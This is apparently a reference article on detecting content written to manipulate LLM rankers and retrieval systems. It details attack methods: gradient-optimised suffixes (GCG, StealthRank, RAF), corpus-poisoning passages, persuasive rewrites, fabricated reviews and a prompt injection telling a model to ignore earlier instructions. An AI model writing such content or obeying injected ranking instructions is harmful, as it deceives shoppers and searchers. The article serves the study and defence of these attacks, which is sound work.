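# Detecting content written to manipulate LLM-based rankers and retrieval systems

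## What is an LLM ranker, and how is its manipulation measured?

A large language model (LLM) ranker reads a query and a list of candidate texts and returns the candidates in order of preference. Search engines, shopping assistants and question-answering systems use these rankers to pick the few pages or products that a user sees. Writers can edit their pages to rank higher, a practice researchers call generative engine optimisation (GEO). Much of this editing is harmless polishing, but some of it adds text that gives a buyer no useful information and serves only to influence the ranking.

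Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SCI-Defense*. They had an LLM rank ten product listings for the query "PCV valve hose" (a part of an engine's crankcase ventilation system), and the Gates EMH151 hose came tenth. They then added a first-person "review" to the Gates listing. Its narrator describes trying several brands, complains that a Dorman hose "failed under pressure and high heat situations", and settles on the Gates hose as the best choice. With the review added and the other nine listings unchanged, the Gates hose came first. GPT-4o mini, the OpenAI model that also did the ranking, made up the review, and an automatic loop revised it over three rounds.

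### From query to answer

A language model cannot read a whole catalogue or the web for every query, so search systems narrow down the documents in stages. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard stages. A retriever, or first stage, searches a very large collection and returns a short ranked list. It may use BM25, a formula that scores the words a document shares with the query, or it may compare vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. A reranker then improves the order of the short list. In a generative search engine, an LLM then reads the top texts and writes an answer that cites some of them.

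Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, examined ten LLM-based search engines: five closed-source products, such as ChatGPT Search and Perplexity, and five open-source projects. They found that eight first rewrite the user's question into one or more queries of their own, so a page's author has to guess the words the engine will search for.

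Rerankers differ in how many documents they process at once. A pointwise reranker scores each candidate separately against the query, and sorting the scores gives the ranking. The cross-encoder, usually a much smaller model than an LLM ranker, works this way. A pairwise reranker compares two documents at a time. A listwise LLM ranker receives all the candidates in one prompt and writes out their order, and this is the type that "LLM ranker" means in this reference. In the hose example, a review that criticizes named rivals can work on a model that receives those rivals as input, whereas a cross-encoder scores the review without them.

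When the list is too long for one prompt, the usual approach is to rerank overlapping windows of it from the bottom up, so that a strong candidate can move up from one window to the next. *CoRank* (2025) uses this approach as a baseline. Microsoft, Google, Cohere and others sell reranking as a service. Lin and colleagues add that AI agents, which search repeatedly while working on a task, can call a reranker at several points. An edited page may therefore be ranked more than once in producing a single answer.

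A manipulated page must first be retrieved, and old-fashioned spam usually isn't. Chen and colleagues tested nine LLM search engines on 1,000 websites that had got into Google's results through established tricks such as link farms and keyword stuffing. The retrieval stage stopped 98.2% of the attempts that reached it, and the engines as a whole stopped 99.78%. A site counted as stopped at retrieval if it was missing from the fetched results, so part of the effect may come from engines searching a different index. The same team also built websites for LLM search, and two of its techniques (stuffing a page with the likely rewritten queries, and splitting its text into segments) doubled the rate of successful manipulation over the baseline.

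Most experiments on ranking manipulation start after the retrieval step. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, assume that the engine has already retrieved the edited page. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compare 15 manipulation methods without a first-stage retriever. These experiments therefore measure how much manipulation helps a page that is already among the candidates to be ranked.

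### Who may edit what

Sellers write product descriptions and companies write their own websites, so the texts that a ranker compares come from parties who gain from a high rank. Pfrommer and colleagues cite an estimate of upwards of $80 billion for the traditional search-optimisation industry, which worked largely on keywords and links. An LLM ranker reads whole descriptions, so sellers and companies have a reason to manipulate the prose itself.

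A threat model specifies what an attacker can and cannot do. In the one that Yu and colleagues use, the attacker controls a single candidate, the target, and may rewrite its text or add to it. The attacker cannot change the other candidates, the query or the ranker, and does not know what defence the platform runs. The platform sees the query and every candidate text before ranking and can demote any candidate it distrusts. It usually does not have the unedited text. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that without the original documents nobody can tell from a ranking whether the model has been fooled, because the "correct" order is unknown. A detector therefore generally has to decide from the text alone.

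Attackers also differ in their access to the ranker. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how each small change to the text would shift the output. The attacker uses these gradients to build a string of tokens to append to the page. This requires a ranker whose weights are public. A black-box attacker can only submit lists and read the ranks that come back. That is enough for an LLM to draft promotional text, check the target's rank and draft again, and the hose review came from such a loop. An attacker with no access rewrites the page once, for instance in a more expert-sounding tone, without feedback from the ranker.

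Nimase and colleagues point out that an attacker can know a model's weights without knowing the prompt in which the platform wraps the candidates. A white-box attacker may therefore optimise against the right model but the wrong prompt, while a black-box attacker who queries the live system observes the effect of the real prompt without seeing its text.

### Why prompt wording and list order matter

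A few words outside the candidate documents can change an LLM ranker's results substantially. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) varied three words in the sentence that tells the model what kind of search assistant it is. It scored the results with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards putting relevant documents near the top. Among prompts with unflattering words, such as "unreliable" or "wrongly", scores on one standard test set ranged from 0.094 to 0.555. This range overstates the risk for a sensible operator, because no platform would tell its own ranker that it is unreliable, and flattering descriptions gave much steadier results.

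The effect of candidate order is harder to avoid, because a prompt must list the candidates in some order. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave three open models the same 25 films or books in 20 different orders. Agreement between the resulting rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), was between 0.58 and 0.70. This means that two rankings of the same items disagreed on the order of about 15 to 21% of pairs. The researchers read the rankings directly from the models' probabilities, so random variation in generated text did not contribute to the disagreement.

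In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) turned rankers' sensitivity to list order into an attack. They chose target items with no recorded relevance to the user, tried up to 50 orderings of each 25-item list, and kept the one most favorable to the target. On film data, reordering alone moved 12% of all targets into the top five from their normal rank outside it. On book data, the figure reached 57% for one model. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, across sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Scoring each item separately removed the effect entirely but somewhat reduced ranking quality. Sellers can't use this attack because they don't control the list order, but researchers testing sellers' edits can mistake the effect of a favorable order for the effect of an edit.

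A fixed correction for position bias would not work because the direction of the bias varies. The models that Pfrommer and colleagues tested favoured products early in the prompt. Bito and colleagues found that a small Llama model put late items in its top five more often than early ones, and Zhang and colleagues found that the best position was a little after the start. In the tests of *ResRank* (2026), a listwise reranker, reversing the retriever's order lowered average ranking quality by more than six points. Real retrievers return items in a roughly sensible order, which reduces the problem in practice.

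The common remedy is to shuffle the list and combine the results from several orders. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Found in the Middle*, running the same list through the model in many orders and taking the ranking closest to all the results. Bito and colleagues found that combining three shuffles raised agreement to between 0.72 and 0.80, still well short of stable. Nimase and colleagues take the target's median rank over ten random orders, using the same ten before and after the edit.

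### Measuring a gain

Their main measure is the normalised rank gain (NRG). If the target has median rank *r* before the edit and *r′* after it, in a list of *L* items, then

NRG = (*r* − *r′*) / (*L* − 1).

A page that climbs from eighth to third in a list of ten scores 5/9, or about 0.56. The hose, which went from tenth to first, scores 9/9 = 1. A page that does not move scores 0, and one that falls scores below 0.

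Average NRG values look small because a page's starting rank limits how much it can gain. In a list of ten, a page that starts second can gain at most 1/9, and a page that starts first can gain nothing. Nimase and colleagues used every item in a list as the target once, so even an attack that always reached first place would average only about 0.5. A mean gain of 0.2 is therefore two fifths of the maximum possible average.

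Pfrommer and colleagues measure manipulation differently. They always promote the lowest-ranked product in a category, which leaves the most room to climb, and divide the number of places it gains by the distance from its starting position to the top. By that rule, a move from eighth to third scores 5/7, or 0.71, rather than 0.56. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares them may conclude that one attack is stronger when the two are identical.

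The evaluation set-up can affect a score more than the formula does. Nimase and colleagues scored the same set of edited texts twice, using texts produced by a gradient method named StealthRank. The mean NRG was 0.25 under the method's own evaluation script and 0.05 under the shared protocol. The two scripts differ in input format, product list layout, query wording and the use of shuffled orders, and the team did not test these differences separately. The perfect score in the hose result might also shrink under ten shuffles, because Yu and colleagues ranked each list in a single order, with the target always last.

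Users rarely look far down a list, so many papers also report top-*k* success, the share of targets that end among the first *k*. This figure needs a baseline. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, 57% of 1,152 attacked listings finished in the top three, but 17% of the targets would have been there anyway. The edits moved 467 listings, or about 41%, into the top three from outside it.

### Measuring a detector

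A detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. Recall is the share of manipulated texts that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmanipulated texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A detector's operating point is the single threshold it uses in deployment, together with the resulting recall and FPR.

Papers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few manipulated texts at a low FPR. Suppose a detector scores 100 clean pages, giving 95 of them 0.1 and the other five 0.6. Of ten manipulated pages, eight score 0.4 and two score 0.9. Each of the eight scores higher than 95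 of the clean pages, and each of the two scores higher than all 100, so the AUROC is 0.96. If the platform requires an FPR of at most 1%, the threshold must be above 0.6, and the detector catches only two of the ten manipulated pages. A threshold of 0.3 would catch all ten but flag 5% of clean pages.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most manipulated text at its operating point. Yu and colleagues tested their detector on listings that an LLM had rewritten to cite sources, many of them invented. The AUROC was 0.952, but at the operating point, where the detector flagged 1.2% of honest texts, it caught 12.7% of the rewrites. They deserve credit for publishing the low figure, since their paper lists TopCited.ai, where the detector already runs in production, among its affiliations.

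Recall counts an edit that achieved nothing as heavily as one that lifted a text to first place. If four edits have gains of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, their mean gain is 0.25. A detector that flags only the two ineffective edits has a recall of 50%, the same as one that flags only the two effective edits. Nimase and colleagues distinguish these detectors by their residual gain. They restore the original text wherever the detector flagged an edit, which sets that edit's gain to zero, and recompute the mean. The residual gain is 0.25 for the first detector and 0 for the second.

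The standard filter against optimised token strings measures perplexity, or how improbable a text is under a language model. Garbled strings score high, but smooth prose like the hose review scores low. The central question is whether filters that catch adversarial strings also catch this kind of fluent manipulation, and how many honest pages they flag.

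## How do gradient-optimised suffixes raise a page's rank?

The garbled strings that a perplexity filter flags come from an automatic search. An attacker who has a model's weights chooses an output, and the search changes a short string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) until the model is likely to produce that output. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the form of this search that later ranking attacks build on, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They designed it for jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse.

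### Greedy coordinate gradient search

The attacker leaves the request as it is and appends a suffix, which can start as a row of exclamation marks. The attacker also fixes how the answer should begin: "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. A model that has begun its answer this way usually goes on to comply. The loss measures how improbable that opening is:

*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*)

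In this formula, *x* is the full prompt including the suffix, *y* is the desired opening, and *p* is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of *y* in turn. The loss is 4.6 when the opening has a probability of 1% and 0.7 when it has a probability of 50%. GCG lowers the loss by changing the suffix.

Testing every possible change would take too long. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a suffix of 20 tokens allows 640,000 single-token swaps, and each test takes a full run of the model. The gradient narrows the choice. The computation represents each token as a "one-hot" vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary token, in which the current token's entry is 1 and all others are 0. One backward pass through the model then estimates, for every position and every vocabulary token, how the loss would change if that token's entry grew. Each step of GCG uses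 these estimates as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens whose gradient promises the largest drop in the loss.
3. Create 512 candidate suffixes. Each differs from the current suffix at one random position, where a random token from the shortlist replaces the old one.
4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its actual loss.
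5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again.

The fourth step matters because the gradient estimates the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a whole token is a large change, so a swap that looks promising may raise the loss. With these default settings, GCG tests about a tenth of the shortlisted swaps in each iteration, or 256,000 candidates over 500 iterations.

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an earlier method that picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. Given the same number of tests, GCG made Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, reproduce 88% of a set of harmful strings exactly, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, also from 2023, the figures were 57% and 3%.

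The team also summed the losses over many requests and several open models, which produced suffixes that worked on models whose weights they did not have. Trying several suffixes in turn, they got GPT-3.5 to comply with 86.6% of 388 harmful requests, but Claude 2 with only 2.1%. Success on these other models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, probably because the suffix began to overfit the models that supplied the gradients, which is also a problem for ranking attacks.

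### From jailbreaks to product lists

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, applied GCG to a shopping assistant. They gave Llama-2 data on ten fictitious coffee machines and a request for an affordable one. In the target product's entry they inserted a string, which they call a strategic text sequence (STS), that began as a row of asterisks. They then optimised it for 2,000 steps to make the model's response open with "1." followed by the target's name. An LLM ranker writes its list from the top, so a response that opens this way ranks the target first.

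One target, the $199 ColdBrew Master, almost never appeared among the model's recommendations without the optimised string, but reached first place within 100 optimisation steps. The $89 QuickBrew Express, which usually came second without the string, needed about 1,000 steps to reach first. With the string in place, Llama-2's answer called the $199 machine "relatively inexpensive", although the list included one for $59.

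These runs kept the products in a fixed order. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the list in 200 trials, the ColdBrew Master's string raised the product's rank in only about 40% of them and changed nothing in most of the rest. The QuickBrew Express's string lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. When the researchers instead reshuffled the products at every step of the search, so that each string had to work in many orders, both strings raised their product's rank much more often. The evidence is still narrow, covering two products, one list, one request and one model from 2023.

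The attack leaves the target's description intact and adds a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and stray formatting marks after it. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) ran STS on four open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. On product data from Kumar and Lakkaraju, the STS strings had average perplexities between 2,449 and 142,747, while promotional text that an LLM wrote for the same products scored between 14 and 35. Tang and colleagues tested only 20 candidates per step, compared with GCG's usual 512, which probably made STS look weaker as a ranking attack than it is.

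### StealthRank: balancing rank, fluency and word choice

Tang and colleagues wanted a suffix that raises the target's rank, reads like ordinary prose and avoids openly promotional words. They expressed each aim as an energy, a number that is low when the suffix does well:

*E*_rank = −log *p*(*z* | *y*)

*E*_flu = −Σᵢ Σᵥ *p*(*v* | *y* before position *i*) · log *q*ᵢ(*v*)

*E*_ngram = overlap between *y* and a list of banned words

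The first energy, *E*_rank, is the GCG loss again, where *y* is the suffix and *z* is "1." plus the product's name. The second, *E*_flu, compares the probability *p* that the language model gives each vocabulary token *v* at each position *i* with the weight *q* that the suffix gives it. It is low when the suffix favours tokens that the model rates as likely. The third, *E*_ngram, penalises banned words such as "top" and "recommend". The paper prints this term with a minus sign, but minimising the energy would then favour the banned words, so the sign must be a plus. The total is 50 · *E*_rank + *E*_flu + 5 · *E*_ngram.

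The search also differs from GCG. Instead of swapping tokens, it stores the suffix as a table of scores, one for each vocabulary token at each position, and adjusts all the scores at once:

*ỹ* ← *ỹ* − *η*∇*E*(*ỹ*) + *ε*

Here *ỹ* is the table of scores, *η* is the step size and *ε* is random noise that shrinks over 2,000 steps. This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, moves towards lower energy while the noise helps it escape poor solutions. At the end, the highest-scoring token at each position becomes the text.

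To see what each term contributes, Tang and colleagues varied the terms' weights in tests on Llama-3.1-8B with the coffee machine data. The last column gives the share of suffixes that contain banned words, among those that reached first place late in the search.

| Setting | Mean rank | Perplexity | With banned words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three energies | 1.2 | 72 | 6% |
| Rank only | 1.6 | 60 | 62% |
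| High weight on avoiding banned words | 1.8 | 115 | 15% |
| High weight on fluency | 1.1 | 59 | 88% |

The differences in rank are too small, given the variation between runs, to show that either constraint weakens the attack. However, the constraints conflict with each other, because fluent promotion naturally uses words like "top" and "recommend". A high weight on fluency brings these words back, and a high weight on avoiding them makes the prose less natural. Unexpectedly, the high weight on avoiding banned words left more of them in the text than the balanced setting did.

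StealthRank's suffixes are only partly readable. They mention real product features, but some words are missing or broken off, and their average perplexity ranged from 51 to 110 across the four models. They are also fragile, and in one run changing a single token moved a product from first place to not being mentioned.

### RAF: choosing readable tokens one at a time

In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) trace much of StealthRank's broken text to its final step, which converts a blend of token scores into one token per position. A blend with low energy can lose both its effect and its readability in this conversion. Their method, Rank Anything First (RAF), uses actual tokens throughout and builds the suffix from left to right, as a language model does.

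At each new position, RAF uses two losses. The ranking loss *L*_tar is the GCG loss averaged over the tokens of the desired output. The readability loss *L*_read is −log *p* of the new token, given the description and the suffix so far. In the first stage, RAF combines the gradients of both losses, with a weight of 300 on ranking, and shortlists 512 tokens. In the second stage, it computes both losses exactly for each of them and adds them up:

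*L* = 40 · *L*_tar + *w* · *L*_read, where *w* = 2 · (*H*_max − *H*) / *H*_max

*H* is the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which measures how uncertain the prediction is, and *H*_max is its largest possible value. After "stainless", the model may predict "steel" with near certainty, so *H* is near 0, *w* is near 2, and readability counts most. After "and", many words are plausible, so *w* falls and the ranking loss counts for more. RAF then draws a token at random, favouring those with a low total loss, and repeats both stages until the choice stops changing.

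Xing and colleagues tested RAF on the same four model families as StealthRank, in randomly ordered lists. Edited products had average ranks between 2.4 and 5.3, where an unedited product would average about 5.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, the full method reached an average rank of 3.69. Removing the readability loss worsened the average rank to 5.01 and raised the perplexity of the description and suffix together from 14 to 75. The team attributes the worse rank to the shortlist changing so much between steps that the search struggled to settle.

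In the same experiments, StealthRank reached average ranks of only 4.3 to 7.3, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 in its own paper. Xing and colleagues write that the original evaluation always put the target last in the list, but Tang and colleagues write that they put it at a random position. The two papers share an author, Xiyang Hu. Suffixes also depend on the prompt used to optimise them, because the gradient passes through all of its words. RAF, for instance, optimises for an answer that begins a list in JSON, a structured data format. In the shared test by Nimase and colleagues, the mean NRG of STS, StealthRank and RAF was only 0.013 to 0.031 under a prompt not used in the searches.

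Larger commercial models may be even harder to manipulate this way. Suffixes that Xing and colleagues optimised on Llama-3.1-8B worked about as well on the other three open models, but on GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the average rank was 5.76. They conclude that the suffixes remain partly effective, but 5.76 is no better than the 5.5 expected without any edit.

RAF's text contains little garbling, so the signs of manipulation are in its content. For one novel in the test catalogue, it generated a claim that the book had won a Pulitzer Prize. Neither loss measures whether a statement is true. Other suffixes continued the product description smoothly but did not improve its rank. Suffixes for different products also tended to use the same stock phrases about materials and ease of use, which a platform could notice by comparing listings.

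### Word swaps and triggers against cross-encoders

Researchers used gradients to attack smaller rankers before GCG existed. An attacker targeting a cross-encoder needs only to raise one score, rather than steer a written list. Two methods from 2022 do this without the ranker's weights. Each trains a substitute model on the real ranker's rankings and takes gradients from the substitute.

*PRADA* (2022) replaces words with synonyms. It finds the words with the largest gradients, up to 50 in a document or 20 in a short passage, and shifts their vectors in the direction that raises the document's score. It then looks for the synonym closest to each shifted vector. PRADA keeps a swap only if the document's rank on the real system improves, so the attacker must query that system repeatedly. Against a ranker built on BERT, a language model from 2018, PRADA raised 96.7% of documents by at least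 one place and changed 4.0% of their words. Chen, He and colleagues (2023) caution in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* that its gains in score can be minimal.

PRADA leaves a few slightly odd word choices in the page but adds no new passage. Human judges judged 85% of the edited documents to be unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals. The figure was 6% when the attacker repeated the query's words instead.

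*Order-Disorder* (2022) describes pairwise anchor-based triggers (PAT), which place six words in front of a passage. The search maximises the sum of three terms: the substitute ranker's score, the log-probability of the words under a language model, and the estimated probability that trigger and passage belong together. The last two terms make the trigger harder to spot but weaken its effect. The team tested the method on the passages ranked lowest among 1,000 candidates. Against MiniLM, a small cross-encoder, the full method raised them by 373 places on average, about a third less than the 557 places gained without those two terms. Pasting the query in front of the passage gained 945 places, but people easily recognised the insertion.

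Making the text readable weakened PAT's effect on rank, whereas in StealthRank and RAF readable text ranked as well as unreadable text or better. LLM rankers may respond more to natural language than cross-encoders do, but the search methods differ too much to be sure. PAT leaves a short phrase at the start of the passage that doesn't quite fit the rest. Its perplexity is higher on average than that of real text, but the ranges overlap.

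### Passages built for dense retrievers

Gradients can also get text past the first stage when that stage is a dense retriever, the kind that compares vectors. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, created passages that match many queries at once. They searched for the text *a* that maximises

(1/|*Q*|) Σ *E*_q(*q*) · *E*_p(*a*)

where *Q* is a set of sample queries, and *E*_q and *E*_p are the retriever's encoders, which turn queries and passages into vectors. The search starts from a random passage of 50 tokens and makes 5,000 token replacements, using HotFlip, an older gradient method that GCG also draws on. To cover more queries, the team groups similar ones and builds a passage for each group.

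A single gradient-optimised passage in a collection of 2.6 million reached the top 20 for 84% of unseen questions when the retriever was Contriever, a model trained without human-labelled examples. Retrievers trained on labelled questions were harder to fool, but 500 passages were enough to fool each of them on at least half the questions. The passages, whose text is plainly unnatural, also worked on other collections, including financial questions, but they almost never worked on a different retriever, and BM25 was unaffected.

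Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, later reduced the time to generate each of these passages from four hours to 15 minutes, but found the attack weaker against newer retrievers. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports that attack success against LLM-based retrievers varies substantially between models and datasets.

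A seller needs a passage that ranks well and also carries a message, so *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) keeps the message fixed and optimises only a 100-token trigger after it. *TROPT* (2026) used a similar design and inserted ten passages into a collection of eight million. On the two retrievers tested, at least one of them appeared in the top ten results for 72% to 76% of unseen queries about the chosen topic.

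Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, adds a limit on perplexity. The method starts from the passage that already ranks first for one chosen query and maximises

sim(*q*, *d*) − 0.1 · max(0, PPL(*d*) − 50)

where sim is the match between the query and the document, and PPL is the document's perplexity. The penalty applies only above 50, a level that about 95% of ordinary passages stay below. The search changes three tokens at a time, because a new noun may need a new adjective beside it. An LLM then adds a sentence that states the attacker's claim in the passage's own style.

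With Contriever as the retriever, these documents reached the top ten for 84.6% of target queries. Their average perplexity was 32.4, close to the 28.4 of ordinary passages, while passages made by Qian's version of the Zhong method scored 847. Lowering the limit to 30 cut the success rate to 76.3%, and raising it to 80 increased the rate to 87.9%. Ten annotators rated 14.7% of the documents as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of ordinary ones, but with 150 of each, the difference was not statistically significant. The added claim itself may be the most reliable sign of manipulation.

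Unlike the passages of Zhong and colleagues, Qian's documents transferred well, reaching the top ten for 64.7% of queries on average across five other retrieval systems, two of them commercial. Some of this success may come from the starting passage, which was already relevant to the query. Qian's main retriever and all four answer-writing models are from 2024 or earlier, and the study lists stronger models as untested.

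A retrieved passage may still fail at reranking. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) points out that most attacks optimise a whole document, while production systems often cut documents into chunks and rerank them separately. Its attack optimises for both steps. Qian found that adding a small cross-encoder reduced attack success from 84.6% to 73.2%. Including a cross-encoder's score in the attack's search raised it to 79.4%, but increased the time per document from 15 to 42 minutes.

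## How does fluent, persuasive text raise a page's rank?

The most readable gradient-optimised suffixes come close to ordinary sales talk, such as a RAF suffix that credited a novel with a Pulitzer Prize. A seller can skip the gradient search and write the sales talk directly, or have an LLM write it. These direct methods differ mainly in how much feedback they use from the ranker, and the simplest uses none.

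### Rewriting a page in a fixed style

In *GEO* (2023), Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues tested nine style instructions, each given to an LLM along with a web page. Five asked for a more authoritative tone, smoother prose, or added statistics, quotations or citations, and all five reappear in later work such as *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025). The other four asked for simpler language, unusual words, technical terms or more of the query's keywords.

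Here is a neutral sentence from an invented kettle listing:

> The kettle holds 1.7 litres and boils a full load in about five minutes.

An authority rewrite of it might read:

> Trusted in demanding kitchens, this 1.7-litre kettle sets the standard for rapid boiling, bringing a full load to temperature in just five minutes.

The kettle rewrite keeps the capacity and the time, although it changes "about" to "just". It also adds the claim that demanding kitchens trust the kettle, which nobody could check. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies edits by the part of the page they change, the operation they use and the cue they target. Under this scheme, a more confident tone changes only the surface of a text, but a rewrite that also makes a stronger factual claim changes its information. The kettle rewrite does both, and an LLM asked to sound authoritative can easily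 go from changing the tone to strengthening the claims.

Adding statistics to a page can change its content, although Aggarwal and colleagues count this style among those that only improve the presentation of existing content. If the page says only that a kettle boils quickly, a rewrite that gives a figure must get it from elsewhere, and an LLM without a source may make it up.

To test the styles, the team built an engine that fetched the top five Google results for a question and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write an answer citing them. They picked one of the five pages at random, rewrote it in each style and compared the answers. They measured the page's share of the answer instead of its rank:

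visibility = words in sentences that cite the page / words in the whole answer

If a sentence cites two pages, the measure splits its words between them. A second version multiplies each sentence's word count by *e*^(−position / number of sentences), because people are more likely to read the beginning of an answer. The first sentence of a four-sentence answer then counts about twice as much as the last.

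Rewriting a page raised its visibility by up to 40%, so a page that had supplied 20% of an answer could supply 28%. Citations, quotations and statistics were among the most effective changes. On Perplexity.ai, a commercial engine, adding quotations raised the average word share from 24.1% to 29.1%. The main results come from a 2023 model, and a larger share of an answer is not the same as a higher rank in a list of products.

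Rewriting in a fixed style is limited because the writer never learns whether it worked. Wen and colleagues describe later systems that tune the rewriting instructions. E-GEO searches for a better prompt for the rewriting model, and AutoGEO learns rules about what an engine prefers, then uses them to guide or train a rewriter.

### Text addressed to the model

A writer can also address the ranker directly. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) called edits that push a model to favour the attacker's page or product "preference manipulation attacks". They tested these attacks on the deployed search products Bing and Perplexity, and on plugins, the outside tools an LLM can choose to call. They also noted that sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by attacking but the answers get worse for everybody when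 all of them do.

Many such attacks are prompt injections, which are instructions placed in content that the model was only supposed to read. A blunt one tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and put a certain camera first. A single guess at the wording often fails, so Pfrommer and colleagues automated the guessing with a tree search borrowed from a jailbreaking method. An attacking LLM writes several injections for the target's page. The search submits each version to the ranker, keeps the ones that rank best, and has the attacking LLM write new variants of those. Texts found this way also worked on Perplexity.

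The search does not need the ranker's weights, but a rank gives much less information than a gradient. The attacking LLM can see that a product moved from eighth to sixth, but not which words caused the move. It has to guess, and the search makes up for wrong guesses with more attempts.

### CORE: appended reasoning and reviews

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, used an argument instead of an instruction to raise a product's rank. In their method, CORE, one LLM (the generator) reads the query, the candidate products and the target, and drafts a case for ranking the target highly. CORE appends the draft to the target's listing and submits the whole list to the ranker. A second LLM (the optimiser) compares the resulting order with the desired one and revises the draft. This repeats until the two orders score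 at least 0.7 on the team's similarity measure or the attempts run out.

The first of the two forms of draft is step-by-step reasoning that compares the target with its rivals. The team chose it because earlier work suggested that a model's own chains of reasoning shape its decisions, so text in that form might influence them. Their example for an air fryer has headed passages on types of fryer, key features and top models. It reads much like a model's own reasoning, but it then calls one Gourmia fryer "the absolute best" available.

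The second form makes the same case as a customer review in the past tense. In the example for the same fryer, the narrator claims to have tested it for six months, says a picky teenager approved of the chicken wings, and complains that a named rival struggles with large cuts of meat. No real buyer wrote this review or the hose review.

Jin and colleagues tested CORE on 15 Amazon product categories with 200 products each, using the top ten search results for every product. The rankers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3. The target was always the last item in the list, and without an edit it never reached the top five because the models largely kept Amazon's order. With the better of CORE's strategies, it reached the top five in 91.4% of cases, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%.

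Starting from last place makes these results more impressive, since the text had to overcome the models' preference for early items. But the ranking prompt helped the attack by telling the models to use only the information provided, which excluded any other knowledge they had of a brand. The appended examples also contain several passages with headings, so their length may account for some of the gain.

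The attacker does not have to use the same model as the platform. In one category, the target came first in at least 69.5% of cases for every pairing in which one of the four models drafted or revised the text and a different one ranked it. Jin and colleagues write that GPT-4o and Claude 4 respond more to reasoning, and Gemini and Grok more to reviews. This holds for kitchen products, but for groceries reviews did better on all four models, so the preference does not look stable.

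The team also tested the texts against each other. They took the top three products in each list, gave one a review, one a reasoning text and one a garbled string, and varied their order. GPT-4o ranked the product with the review first about three quarters of the time when it was listed first, but 26.5% of the time when it was listed last, after the product with the reasoning text and then the one with the string. A persuasive page can thus lose much of its advantage when a rival above it is persuasive too.

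Twenty annotators judged 62.1% of the reasoning passages to be manipulated, compared with 18.4% of the reviews and 12.0% of unedited texts. Shoppers expect to see reviews on a product page, but not someone thinking aloud about which product to recommend.

### Models that write connecting sentences

Comparisons with rivals don't affect a cross-encoder's score, so attacks on these smaller rankers target the match between the query and the page. IDEM, a 2023 method, uses the text-generating model BART to write sentences that connect the two, then inserts one into the page where it reads naturally and raises the score. For example, if the query is "does green tea help with sleep" and the page sells a herbal capsule, the inserted sentence might say that people who wonder whether green tea helps them sleep often try herbal capsules as well. That sentence contains no command or false statistic,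 and the surrounding sales text is unchanged.

Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, trained LLMs to write such sentences. Their method, CRAFT, has three stages:

1. For each training query, an LLM reads the documents that already rank highest and writes candidate sentences for the target. CRAFT inserts them at several positions, has the ranker score each version and lets the LLM revise the failures. This builds a collection of edits with known effects.
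2. The team fine-tunes an LLM on the collection, so that it learns to write a suitable sentence for a given query and document.
3. Where several edits exist for the same query and document, the model learns to prefer the ones that gained more places.

The model's weights already reflect the ranker's feedback, so during the attack the model writes its sentence in a single pass without querying the ranker. A platform that limits or monitors repeated queries would therefore notice the earlier collection of training data but not the attack itself. Bigdeli and colleagues report that the texts also raised documents' ranks on other kinds of rankers, including LLM rankers.

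Instead of adding a sentence, an attacker can rewrite the whole document. AttChain does this by having an LLM revise it step by step to resemble higher-ranked competitors. Bigdeli and colleagues object that the rewritten text can drift from the message it was meant to promote. A seller gains nothing from a top-ranked page that no longer recommends the product, which is a good reason to add one sentence and leave the rest unchanged.

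### SIREN: claims compared with commands

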